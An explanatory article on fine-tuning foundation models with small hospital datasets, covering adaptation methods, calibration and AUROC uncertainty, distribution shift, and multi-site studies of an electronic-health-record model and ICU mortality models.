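# Fine-tuning foundation models on small hospital datasets: performance, bias and monitoring for distribution shift

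## Foundation models, fine-tuning and distribution shift in hospitals

A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad, mostly unlabelled data so that other people can adapt it to many tasks. Large language models such as GPT-4 are the best-known examples. In medicine, the pretraining data may be health records, clinical notes, X-rays or photographs of the retina. A hospital usually wants something much narrower from such a model, namely the probability that a particular patient has or will develop a disease, in a form that a doctor can act on.

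A hospital can train a model from scratch on its own records (local training), run a model built elsewhere unchanged, or adapt a pretrained model with its own cases. Running an outside model unchanged is the cheapest option, but these models often perform worse at a new site. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 or more on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Local training avoids that problem, but a few hundred cases are very little data for setting the millions of weights in a modern network. Adaptation is a compromise, and how well it works depends on how much of the model the hospital changes and how far its patients differ from those in the original data. A hospital with few cases may not be able to tell how well it has worked.

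### Pretraining

Medical data is expensive to label because someone with clinical training has to look at each scan and record what it shows. Pretraining avoids the need for these labels by using an artificial task whose answers are already in the data. Developers train the model to fill in a blanked-out part of an image, recover a hidden word in a note, or predict the next code in a patient's record. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) call the artificial task the pretext task and the clinical one the downstream task.

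In symbols, pretraining finds weights θ* that minimise the error on the pretext task over a large number of unlabelled examples. The hospital then takes its M labelled patients, each with inputs x and outcome y, and looks for further weights φ that solve

φ* = argmin (1/M) Σ ℓ( f(x; θ*, φ), y )

where f is the model's prediction and ℓ is the penalty for getting it wrong. M may be 300 when the pretraining set ran to millions. In local training there is no θ*. Every weight starts at random, and the 300 patients have to do all the work.

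Pretraining mainly gives the hospital a good embedding, the list of numbers the model uses internally to represent a patient, note or image. Patients who are alike in ways that mattered for the pretext task end up with similar embeddings, but those similarities may not be clinically relevant.

### From linear probe to continued pretraining

The linear probe is the lightest form of adaptation. The hospital freezes every pretrained weight, runs each patient's data through the model once, and trains a simple classifier on the resulting embeddings. In a lung-nodule experiment by Phuntsho and colleagues, this meant 131,329 trainable weights, compared with 46,286,401 for the whole network. A probe needs few labelled cases and little computing, and it cannot damage the pretrained model because that model's weights stay fixed.

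The probe can still overfit, fitting accidents of the training cases instead of a pattern that holds for new patients. Its 131,329 weights are enough to memorise a few hundred patients unless training penalises large weights. The more serious limit is that a probe can only use what is already in the embedding. If pretraining never rewarded the model for telling a faint early lesion from normal tissue, the embedding will lack the information the probe needs to do so.

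Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes most of the model and trains a small set of weights inside it. Methods differ in which weights they train. *Benchmarking Foundation Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Prognosis Prediction in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its output), scaling vectors and low-rank adapters. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps W fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. A 1,000-by-1,000 W holds a million weights. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, they hold 16,000 together.

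The savings on real models are about that large or larger. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization* (2026) adapted a language model by training 4.7 million weights instead of 783 million, and the result took up about 18 megabytes per task instead of 3 gigabytes. A hospital could keep one frozen model and a small add-on for each task. Training fewer weights also leaves less room to overfit, so the method suits a hospital with some labelled cases but not many. The risk is mostly underfitting, because the correction may be too small for the task or in the wrong layers. The method is also weak under severe class imbalance, where very few patients have the outcome, according to the *Benchmarking* paper.

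A hospital can also retrain only the later layers of a network. Early layers in an image model respond to edges and textures, which are useful across tasks, while later layers are more specific to the task. Howard and Ruder's gradual unfreezing starts by training only the last layer, then adds one more layer after each pass through the data. A related technique gives every layer its own learning rate, small for the early layers and larger for the late ones. There is no general rule for how many layers to retrain. Scanners differ in the fine texture that early layers respond to, so if these layers are frozen, they can stay fitted to images from the source site (where the model was trained) when the model is used at the target site (where it is to be deployed).

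Full fine-tuning changes every weight. It often performs best when there are enough labelled cases, because the model can adapt its features to a new scanner or population, but it overfits most readily when there are few. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) traced another failure to the start of training, when the new classifier on top has random weights. The layers below change while the classifier learns, which distorts features that had worked for many kinds of input and ties them to the fine-tuning sample. The model then does better than a linear probe on cases like those in the sample but worse on cases unlike them, at least when the pretrained features are good and the cases differ greatly from the sample. The paper suggests training the classifier alone first and unfreezing the other weights only once it performs reasonably well,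 which adds little computation.

Continued pretraining needs no labels, so it can use the old, unannotated data that hospitals have in bulk. The hospital resumes the pretext task on its own records or images, usually updating all the weights, and then trains the model on the clinical task by one of the methods above. This approach requires the most computing. The model also learns local patterns indiscriminately, including some potential shortcuts, such as a scanner's signature that happens to be associated with sicker patients.

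### Catastrophic forgetting

When a model learns something new, it can lose what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the literature on it goes back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. It happens because the same weights hold the old and new knowledge, and training adjusts them to reduce errors on the new cases without measuring the errors this introduces on others.

A hospital that wants a sepsis model may not care whether the model can still summarise a discharge letter. Forgetting matters when it makes the model worse at assessing the hospital's own patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) points to rare conditions, disease subtypes and particular groups of patients. A local sample of 300 might include two people with some rare condition, or none. Fine-tuning on that sample then does nothing to preserve what the model learned about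 the condition in pretraining, and a local test set of the same size will not expose the loss.

*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) lists remedies for forgetting, including rehearsal, which mixes old data with new data, and knowledge distillation, which uses the old model's outputs as extra targets. Other methods penalise large changes to the weights. Rehearsal is difficult for hospitals because they often can't access the pretraining data and have to find a substitute.

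Evidence is split on whether LoRA, which freezes most of the model, reduces forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a language model learning several tasks in a row forgot far less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, though its final accuracy was also lower. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found that LoRA gave no protection once it had learned as much as full fine-tuning. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), which trained a model on official clinical guidelines, found that LoRA forgot more. LoRA probably forgets less partly because it learns less, but that does not explain the Brazilian result. Because W is frozen, deleting the correction BA restores the original model exactly. While the correction is in place, however, it alters the output for every patient, including those it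 was never trained on.

### AUROC, calibration error and the Brier score

Whichever method a hospital picks, it gets a predicted risk for each patient and has to check how accurate those predictions are.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome that the model flags) against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting half. Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed radiologists this equivalence in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*.

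AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an ovarian cancer model. Dividing every risk by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a surgeon who followed the new numbers would not offer advanced surgery even to the woman at highest risk.

Calibration is the property that breaks in that example. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the patients by predicted risk into groups, typically 5 or 10, and compute

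ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × | average predicted risk in group g − observed proportion in group g |

where n_g is the number of patients in the group and n the total. The result depends on how one draws the groups, and it hides whether the model overestimates or underestimates, which is why Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of predicted against observed risk. It is also noisy in small samples. Suppose 330 patients, of whom 30 have the outcome, fall into ten groups of 33. In a group whose true risk is 9%, the observed proportion has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would show some calibration error here through luck alone.

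The Brier score combines ranking and calibration. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score is 0. The score depends heavily on how common the outcome is. A useless model that gives everybody the average risk π scores π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do. In the second case, a Brier score of 0.08 is barely better than useless. A scaled version, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the useless model's score, is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one.

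None of these measures settles whether a model is worth using, since none of them weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary operation.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write P(x, y) for the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, that is, how often each combination of patient characteristics x and outcome y turns up. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

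Distribution shift means that P(x, y) differs between the training data and the data from the target site or the current year. Guan and colleagues classify shifts by which factor of P(x, y) changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, a hospital might apply a model trained on elderly patients to younger ones, when patient features relate to the disease in the same way in both groups. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. During an outbreak, for instance, many more patients have the disease, but its presentation is the same as before. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. If a new guideline moves the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, the same test result can lead to a different diagnosis.

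The distinction is useful because the shifts harm a model in different ways. For example, label shift occurs when a model trained where 10% of patients develop sepsis is used at a hospital where 20% do, but patients with and without sepsis look the same as before. The model still ranks patients equally well, so its AUROC doesn't change, but its predicted risks are all too low. The prior odds of sepsis have risen from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, and by Bayes' rule every patient's odds should rise by the same factor. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% therefore has an actual risk of 20%, and a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to an actual risk of 49%. Recalibration can correct this by refitting how scores map to risks, without changing the rest of the model.

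Under covariate shift, a model that had P(y | x) exactly right would stay right. Real models only approximate P(y | x), and they are least accurate where training data were sparse, which may be where the new patients are. AUROC can also fall even when the model's estimates are as accurate as before, because the new patients may be more alike than the old ones and so harder to rank. Concept shift is the most serious kind of shift because the rule the model learned has become wrong. Statistical tests on incoming data can detect a change in P(x), but a pure concept shift leaves P(x) unchanged and can be detected only from outcomes.

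A single real event can involve more than one kind of shift. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, classifies a software update on a mammography machine as covariate drift because it alters pixel brightness. But the same pixel values then correspond to different tissue, so P(y | x) also changes. The review classifies differences in how hospitals define sepsis as target drift, its term for a change in P(y). By Guan's definitions, these differences are at least partly concept shift, since the same patient can count as septic in one hospital and not in another.

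The same mathematics describes distribution shift between two hospitals and between two years at one hospital. In practice, a hospital faces the difference between sites on the day it installs a model, when it can still adapt the model. Shift over time, called drift, happens later and without warning.

### How small is a small test set?

Suppose a hospital has set aside 330 patients for testing, 30 with the outcome and 300 without, and its model reaches an AUROC of 0.85. How far could that figure be off by chance? Hanley and McNeil derived an approximate standard error. With A for the AUROC, n₁ for the number of positive cases and n₀ for the negatives,

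SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁ n₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both rank above one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive ranks above two random negatives. Q₁ is approximately A/(2 − A), and Q₂ is approximately 2A²/(1 + A). For A = 0.85, these give 0.7391 and 0.7811. The numerator of the variance is then 0.13 + 0.48 + 17.52 = 18.13. Dividing by 9,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.045, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.94.

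Almost all of that uncertainty comes from having only 30 positives. With unlimited negatives, the standard error would still be 0.044. These numbers are realistic. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of a blood marker in patients with acute lung failure, planned for about 41 positives and 152 negatives and accepted a standard error of 0.047.

Suppose the hospital compares two models whose true AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.89. If it tests both on the same patients, the errors in the two estimates partly cancel, because a patient who is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. The variance of the difference is SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r SE₁ SE₂, where r is the correlation between the two estimates. The table gives the standard error of the difference and the chance that a two-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference, for the full test set and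 for a subgroup about a quarter the size.

| Correlation r | 30 positives, 300 negatives: standard error | Chance of detection | 8 positives, 75 negatives: standard error | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (different patients) | 0.060 | 10% | 0.117 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 16% | 0.083 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.027 | 31% | 0.053 | 12% |

Even with strongly correlated models, the hospital would miss a real AUC improvement of 0.04 about two times in three. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated that detecting a rise from 0.80 to 0.84 with 80% probability requires between 225 and 919 positive cases and as many negatives, depending on the correlation and the type of test result. Where one patient in eleven has the outcome, collecting even 225 positives means following some 2,500 patients. The hospital cannot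 use any patient in the test set for fine-tuning.

Estimates for the subgroup are less certain. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so having a quarter of the patients roughly doubles the error, to 0.087 for a single model with an AUROC of 0.85. The usual confidence interval would then run from 0.68 to 1.02. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so this is a sign that the approximation is becoming unreliable. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the formula with a more exact method on forty drug-screening datasets and found close agreement, with the largest discrepancies where there were only eight or sixteen positives. The formula also assumes independent observations. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, it can understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions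 or when the classes are very unequal.

Fairness criteria generally call for comparing groups of patients, which is harder still because the groups consist of different people, so the errors do not cancel. If the smaller group has 8 positives and 75 negatives, the larger has the remaining 22 and 225, and the AUROC is 0.85 in both, the standard error of the gap in AUROC is about 0.10. An observed gap would have to reach 0.20 before the hospital could rule out chance.

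## A Stanford records model adapted in Toronto and Boston

Hospitals record much of what happens to a patient as codes for diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and lab tests, each with a time and sometimes a value. A model can be pretrained on these records by learning to predict the next code, but many hospitals lack the patients or computing power to do this themselves and would have to use a model pretrained elsewhere.

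*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model pretrained on Stanford records works on data from two other hospitals. The model, CLMBR-T-base, has 141 million weights, and Stanford researchers had pretrained it on the records of 2.57 million patients. The cohort from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) was 37,960 inpatients with a median age of 7. The Boston cohort was 44,055 adults with a median age of 56, drawn from MIMIC-IV, a public database of people admitted to intensive care or the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

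The models predicted eight outcomes. Three concern the hospital stay: death in hospital, a stay of seven days or more, and readmission within 30 days. The other five are severe lab abnormalities: low blood sugar, low sodium, high potassium, anaemia and low platelets. The models made each prediction at midnight on the day of admission (or of discharge, for readmission), using everything in the record up to then.

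### From coded events to a predicted risk

CLMBR-T-base has a vocabulary of the 65,536 most frequent codes in its pretraining data and stores a list of numbers for each code. Given a patient's record x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the model looks up the numbers for each event and passes them through twelve layers, which adjust each event's numbers according to the events before it. In pretraining, the model used the output to predict the next code. For prediction at a hospital, the output serves as the patient's embedding R, which has 768 numbers.

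A logistic regression then turns the embedding into a risk:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·R + b)))

Here w is a list of 768 weights and b is a constant. In this linear probe, the hospital fits only these 769 numbers, separately for each outcome, with a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues also tried continued pretraining on each hospital's records before fitting the probe.

They compared the Stanford model with two kinds of local training. The simpler kind was gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data that builds small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs were counts of each code's occurrences in the last day, in the week before that, and earlier, which gave about 30,000 columns at SickKids and 80,000 in Boston. The more computationally demanding kind was a foundation model with the same design as Stanford's, pretrained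 from scratch on up to 1.6 million SickKids patients or 290,000 Boston patients.

### Results with all the labelled data

The table gives averages over the eight outcomes, with expected calibration error (ECE) alongside AUROC.

| Model | SickKids AUROC | Boston AUROC | SickKids ECE | Boston ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
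| Stanford model, continued pretraining | 0.901 | 0.848 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Foundation model pretrained locally | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The unchanged Stanford model had a higher AUROC than the trees at both hospitals, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.072 at SickKids and −0.010 to 0.062 in Boston). After continued pretraining, its advantage was significant at both hospitals, and it did about as well as a model pretrained entirely on local data.

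The intervals are wide partly because the lead varied widely between outcomes. Low sodium contributed most to the lead at SickKids, where only 92 patients had it, about 14 of them in the test set. The trees scored 0.783 on this outcome, with an interval from 0.579 to 0.957, while the Stanford model scored 0.925 unchanged and 0.957 after continued pretraining. Without low sodium, the average lead at SickKids drops from about 0.03 to 0.01 for the unchanged model and from about 0.05 to 0.03 for the adapted one. The unchanged model's advantage therefore depends mostly on those 14 or so patients, but the adapted model still leads without them, on six of the remaining seven outcomes.

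The exception at both hospitals was long stays, for which the trees beat the adapted model by 0.866 to 0.839 at SickKids and by 0.831 to 0.823 in Boston, where they were also 0.003 ahead on anaemia. Long stays were the most common outcome at both hospitals, so the trees had thousands of positive cases to learn from. With that many, a model can probably learn which of 30,000 code counts matter, whereas a linear probe can use only the 768 numbers that the pretrained model produces.

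Most of the outcomes in the table are rare, so even a small calibration error can be large relative to the actual rate. For death at SickKids, the trees had an ECE of 0.013, more than twice the actual death rate of 0.0057, while the adapted Stanford model had an ECE of 0.002. A low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model is useful for an outcome like this, because a useless model that gave every child the average risk would also score close to zero. The adapted model's low ECE is more meaningful because its AUROC was also higher than the trees'. Recalibrating the trees might have removed much of their error, but the study's methods do not include that step.

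### What 128 examples means

Guo and colleagues also trained with fewer labelled admissions, from 1,024 down to 2. Half the admissions in each sample had the outcome. They repeated each experiment with 20 different samples and reported the average. The full results are in the supplement to the preprint *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2023). In the table, "adapted" means after continued pretraining.

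| Labelled examples | SickKids: trees | SickKids: unchanged | SickKids: adapted | Boston: trees | Boston: unchanged | Boston: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.807 | 0.567 | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| 128 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.850 | 0.710 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 1,024 | 0.809 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.807 |
| All | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

In the study's best-known finding, the adapted model needed only 128 examples, under 1% of the training data, to nearly match trees trained on all of it. It scored 0.850 against the trees' 0.855 at SickKids, and 0.798 against 0.807 in Boston. In Boston it needed 1,024 examples to match them, and at that sample size the unchanged Stanford model had fallen slightly behind trees trained on the same examples.

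The larger problem is that 128 examples must include 64 patients with the outcome. If the outcome is death, a hospital has to wait until 64 patients have died, and the rarer the outcome, the more admissions this takes.

| Outcome | SickKids: frequency | Admissions for 64 cases | Boston: frequency | Admissions for 64 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 16.1% | 400 | 27.7% | 230 |
| Readmission | 6.0% | 1,100 | 0.6% | 10,900 |
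| Anaemia | 2.8% | 2,300 | 6.7% | 950 |
| Low platelets | 1.9% | 3,300 | 3.0% | 2,100 |
| Low blood sugar | 1.2% | 5,300 | 1.6% | 3,900 |
| High potassium | 0.9% | 6,900 | 0.9% | 7,500 |
| Death | 0.57% | 11,200 | 3.6% | 1,800 |
| Low sodium | 0.24% | 26,400 | 0.9% | 7,300 |

At SickKids, 216 of 37,960 patients died, so recording 64 deaths would take about 11,200 admissions. The cohort built up over nearly five years, so a large children's hospital would need roughly a year and a half to admit that many patients, and a small one could need a decade.

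When an outcome had too few positive cases to fill half the sample, the study used all of them. This rule hardly affects the 128-example result, because the training set held 70% of the patients and even low sodium at SickKids had about 64 positive cases. But the 20 samples for that outcome must have contained nearly the same positive cases and differed mainly in their negatives. The rule matters more at 1,024 examples, because a balanced sample would need 512 deaths and SickKids had about 150 to train on.

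The study also used labelled patients beyond the 128 examples. It kept its validation sets at full size, about 5,700 patients at SickKids and 6,600 in Boston, and used them to choose the strength of the penalty in the logistic regression. Guo and colleagues assumed that hospitals would have larger sets for evaluation, and they note that they did not explore the size of the validation set.

Balanced samples also distort the predicted risks. A model trained on data where half the patients die will predict far too many deaths, so before measuring calibration the study corrected each risk p using the true frequency of the outcome, b′:

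p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − b′)/b′)

This formula is Bayes' rule, as for label shift. With b′ = 0.0057, a raw prediction of 50% becomes 0.57%, and one of 90% becomes 4.9%. To apply the formula, a hospital needs b′, which it can estimate only by counting deaths over many admissions.

Labels for these eight outcomes take almost no work to obtain, because the hospital's own records show who died or had low sodium. A hospital that waited for 11,200 admissions to get 64 deaths would also have about 11,100 survivors, and no reason to train on only 64 of them. The study did not test how well trees would do if trained on all of those admissions. Its 128-example result is more useful where a clinician has to read each chart to confirm a diagnosis and the hospital already has a long list of likely cases.

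A next-code model can also make predictions with no labelled cases. It generates, say, 100 possible continuations of a patient's record, and the predicted risk is the share of them that contain the outcome. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), a commentary by two of the study's co-authors and a colleague, warns that these shares are not calibrated probabilities. *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are also very noisy for rare events. For a child with a 0.57% risk of death, 100 continuations would include no deaths more than half the time, giving a predicted risk of zero.

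### How much local data continued pretraining needs

Continued pretraining uses unlabeled patient records, and Guo and colleagues tested how many it needs by repeating it on 0.1% to 80% of each hospital's data. They report that it took 60 to 90% less data than pretraining from scratch to reach the same performance. At SickKids, the adapted model needed 10% of the patients (up to 160,000) to become statistically indistinguishable from the fully trained local model. In Boston it needed 40%, or about 116,000. Training was also 70% faster at SickKids and 58% faster in Boston.

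Models with statistically indistinguishable scores may still differ in performance, however. With 10% of the SickKids data, the adapted model scored 0.887 against the local model's 0.900, and the confidence interval included a deficit of up to 0.030. The adapted model needed 40% of the data to reach 0.898. For a hospital that wants the local model's full performance, the reduction in data at SickKids is therefore closer to 60% than 90%.

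With little data, continued pretraining had no measurable effect. On 1% of the SickKids data, about 16,000 patients, the adapted model scored 0.876, slightly below the unchanged model's 0.880. On 1% of the Boston data, the scores were 0.830 and 0.828, respectively. A small hospital may therefore be limited to the unchanged model, the version that did not significantly beat the trees.

A hospital with enough records can do better by pretraining its own foundation model than by using Stanford's unchanged. At SickKids, the local model overtook Stanford's when pretrained on between 10% and 20% of the data (160,000 to 320,000 patients), although the difference only became significant at 80%. In Boston, it did so between 1% and 5% (3,000 to 15,000 patients). The gap between the two hospitals is smaller when measured in codes. Boston patients had about 620 codes each in the pretraining data and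 SickKids patients about 60, so the crossover came at 10 to 20 million codes at SickKids and 2 to 9 million in Boston. Once the Stanford model had continued pretraining on the same local data, the local model no longer had a significant advantage at any size.

The choice of outside model mattered too. When Guo and colleagues moved the SickKids foundation model to Boston unchanged, its average AUROC was 0.782, well below the trees. The Boston model scored 0.851 at SickKids, about the same as the trees there. The Stanford model did significantly better in both places, which Guo and colleagues attribute to its larger and more varied patient population. But Stanford's data came from an adult hospital and a children's hospital, so its model was trained on data from patients like those at both sites, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this similarity from the effect of size.

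### Tests at Stanford and Columbia

Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHRSHOT*, had released the Stanford model along with a benchmark of 15 tasks on 6,739 Stanford patients. They also froze the model and fitted a logistic regression. With up to 64 examples per class, this approach outperformed gradient-boosted trees in all four groups of tasks. Logistic regression and random forests trained on the same code counts as the boosted trees did about as well as them, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the result. With more than 64 examples per class, the trees did better than the model at predicting new diagnoses in the coming year. Wornow and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict the next code prepares it poorly for predictions over a year, and that trees may be able to make these predictions from a few indicative codes. The benchmark isn't independent support for the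 Toronto and Boston results, because the two studies share authors and this one tested the model only on Stanford patients.

The most thorough independent test came from Columbia University. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) compared six foundation models with the best of four conventional methods on 14 tasks. For most of the study, they pretrained every model locally, on Columbia's records or on MIMIC-IV. The best foundation models ranked patients more accurately than the conventional methods, but their advantage often shrank as the number of labelled patients rose from 100 to 100,000. These results agree with those of Guo and colleagues.

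The results for rare outcomes agree less well. Columbia's foundation models gained little on stroke and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, each affecting under 1% of the patients at risk, whereas in Toronto some of the largest gains were on outcomes that rare. The kind of outcome may explain the difference. Low sodium or death during a hospital stay often follows from how sick a patient already is, and signs of that appear throughout the record. A first diagnosis of leukaemia within a year may depend on a few codes that the pretraining objective did little to preserve. Full fine-tuning on 100,000 labelled patients did not reliably help, and it made predictions worse for stroke and fatty liver disease in MIMIC-IV.

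With few labels, the best foundation model at Columbia was less well calibrated than the conventional methods, the reverse of the finding in Toronto and Boston. Hospitals should therefore check calibration on their own patients, whichever method they use.

Jeanselme and colleagues also tested a different Stanford model, built on the Mamba architecture, which they froze and used with a local linear probe. It consistently did worse than both the same design pretrained at Columbia and the conventional methods. In Toronto and Boston, by contrast, the unchanged CLMBR-T-base had performed about as well as the tree-based models.

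Part of the difference may lie in the model itself, since even the version pretrained at Columbia ranked slightly below the best conventional method on average. The records also differed, with Columbia patients averaging 118.4 distinct events a year and Stanford patients 28.6. Nobody tried continued pretraining on the borrowed model, so the Columbia result is evidence against using a model unchanged but does not show whether adaptation would have worked. It covers only one model and one hospital. The team wanted to test a second Stanford model, MOTOR, but could not find out which units its pretraining data used for lab measurements.

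### When the codes don't match

A model with a fixed vocabulary has no embedding for a code that was absent from its pretraining data, so it drops the test or prescription that the code records. This is a severe form of covariate shift, and it can occur even when the patients at two hospitals are identical.

Guo and colleagues converted both hospitals' records to a common standard, the OMOP data model, before running the Stanford model. It still processed 50.9% fewer events at SickKids than the local foundation model did, and 30.9% fewer in Boston. Continued pretraining kept the same vocabulary, so it didn't restore the missing events. The adapted model still matched the local one, so many of those events must have been redundant or unimportant for these eight outcomes, though they might matter more for others. Chandak and colleagues note that most records models are never used beyond the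 dataset they were trained on, because they lack a shared vocabulary. Their own study trains a separate model for each of three datasets.

*Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one of two SickKids studies that year, compared ways of turning records into tokens, the units a model takes as input. A high glucose reading can be one joint token meaning "glucose, ninth decile" or two separate tokens, one for glucose and one for the decile. Joint tokens gave better predictions on 73 of 74 tasks, though the average gain was only 0.008 in AUROC, and reduced the computing needed for pretraining by 39.5%. The benefit appeared only when the records included values. With separate tokens, the model has to learn that "ninth decile" means one thing after glucose and another after creatinine, a measure of kidney function.

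Joint tokens also make the vocabulary two to three times larger, so more tokens may be missing from another hospital's data. When the team applied the SickKids vocabulary to the Boston data, 69.8% of events had no matching token. Without retraining, the best SickKids model scored 0.815 on the Boston data, compared with 0.842 for a model pretrained in Boston. Joint tokens helped as much in Boston as at SickKids. Recording each step of a lab order, from request to result, had helped at SickKids but made no difference in Boston.

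*PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vocabulary with text descriptions of codes. Earlier work had used such descriptions to move predictions between hospitals and languages, mostly in models trained for one task at a time. PORTER uses them in a foundation model that serves many tasks. A frozen language model turns a description such as "Measurement: serum glucose" into a list of numbers, t, so two names for the same test should get similar lists. A small network takes the measured value, expressed as its position within the lab's normal range where one is available, and computes a scaling γ and a shift β. The event's final representation is (1 + γ)t + β, where the multiplication is element by element.

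To test the effect of vocabulary alone, the team kept the same SickKids patients and outcomes but changed the event names from OMOP's to the hospital's own. The two sets of descriptions had only two entries in common. With no retraining except new linear probes, PORTER reached an AUROC of 0.848 on the unfamiliar names, compared with 0.873 for a model pretrained on them. Guo, Vettese and colleagues describe this as recovering 97.1% of the performance, which is generous because the percentage is measured from zero, while chance is an AUROC of 0.5. A version that assigned each description a random list of numbers still reached 0.780, because it had the lab values, the timing of events and newly fitted probes. Measured from that baseline, using the meaning of the descriptions recovered about 73% of the possible improvement.

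In the move to Boston, using all the events closed only about a third of the gap between a fixed-vocabulary model from SickKids and a model pretrained in Boston. The fixed-vocabulary model dropped 69% of the events and averaged 0.810 over 36 tasks. PORTER used every event and averaged 0.823, while the model pretrained in Boston averaged 0.848. Without its network for measured values, PORTER scored 0.804, below the fixed-vocabulary model. The remaining gap of 0.025 could come from imperfect descriptions, but the move was also from children in Toronto to adults in intensive care and emergency medicine in Boston, a difference that translating codes cannot remove.

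## Intensive care models moved to new hospitals

Intensive care units everywhere record blood pressure, oxygen levels, kidney function and the drugs used to support circulation. A model built on these measurements should transfer fairly easily between hospitals if the outcome it predicts depends mainly on the patient's condition, but some outcomes also depend on how the hospital works.

Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, compared one outcome of each sort, death in intensive care and discharge within 48 hours. They used a separate network for each outcome, both trained on MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. These small recurrent networks read a stay hour by hour and learned from labelled outcomes, so they are not foundation models. The study is still relevant to fine-tuning because it tests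 whether weights learned at one hospital are a better starting point than random ones.

The team moved both networks to AmsterdamUMCdb (a Dutch university hospital), eICU (many US hospitals) and HiRID (Bern, Switzerland). The table gives the AUROC for the unchanged MIMIC model, the same design trained locally from scratch, and the MIMIC model after full fine-tuning.

| Outcome | New database | Unchanged | Local training | Fine-tuned |
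|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| Death | eICU | 0.834 | 0.950 | 0.955 |
| Death | HiRID | 0.868 | 0.971 | 0.986 |
| Discharge | Amsterdam | 0.651 | 0.823 | 0.815 |
| Discharge | eICU | 0.552 | 0.716 | 0.698 |
| Discharge | HiRID | 0.570 | 0.759 | 0.734 |

At all three sites, fine-tuning performed better for death and local training performed better for discharge, though the discharge result is less certain. Each stay contributes several time windows, which are not independent, so Pardo and colleagues repeated the comparison by resampling whole stays. Local training then led by only 0.005 on eICU, and fine-tuning led by 0.017 in Amsterdam. They could not run this test on HiRID. They therefore do not claim that either method ranks patients better for discharge. They still recommend local training for it, because it does about as well and because they expect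 discharge to depend on local organisation.

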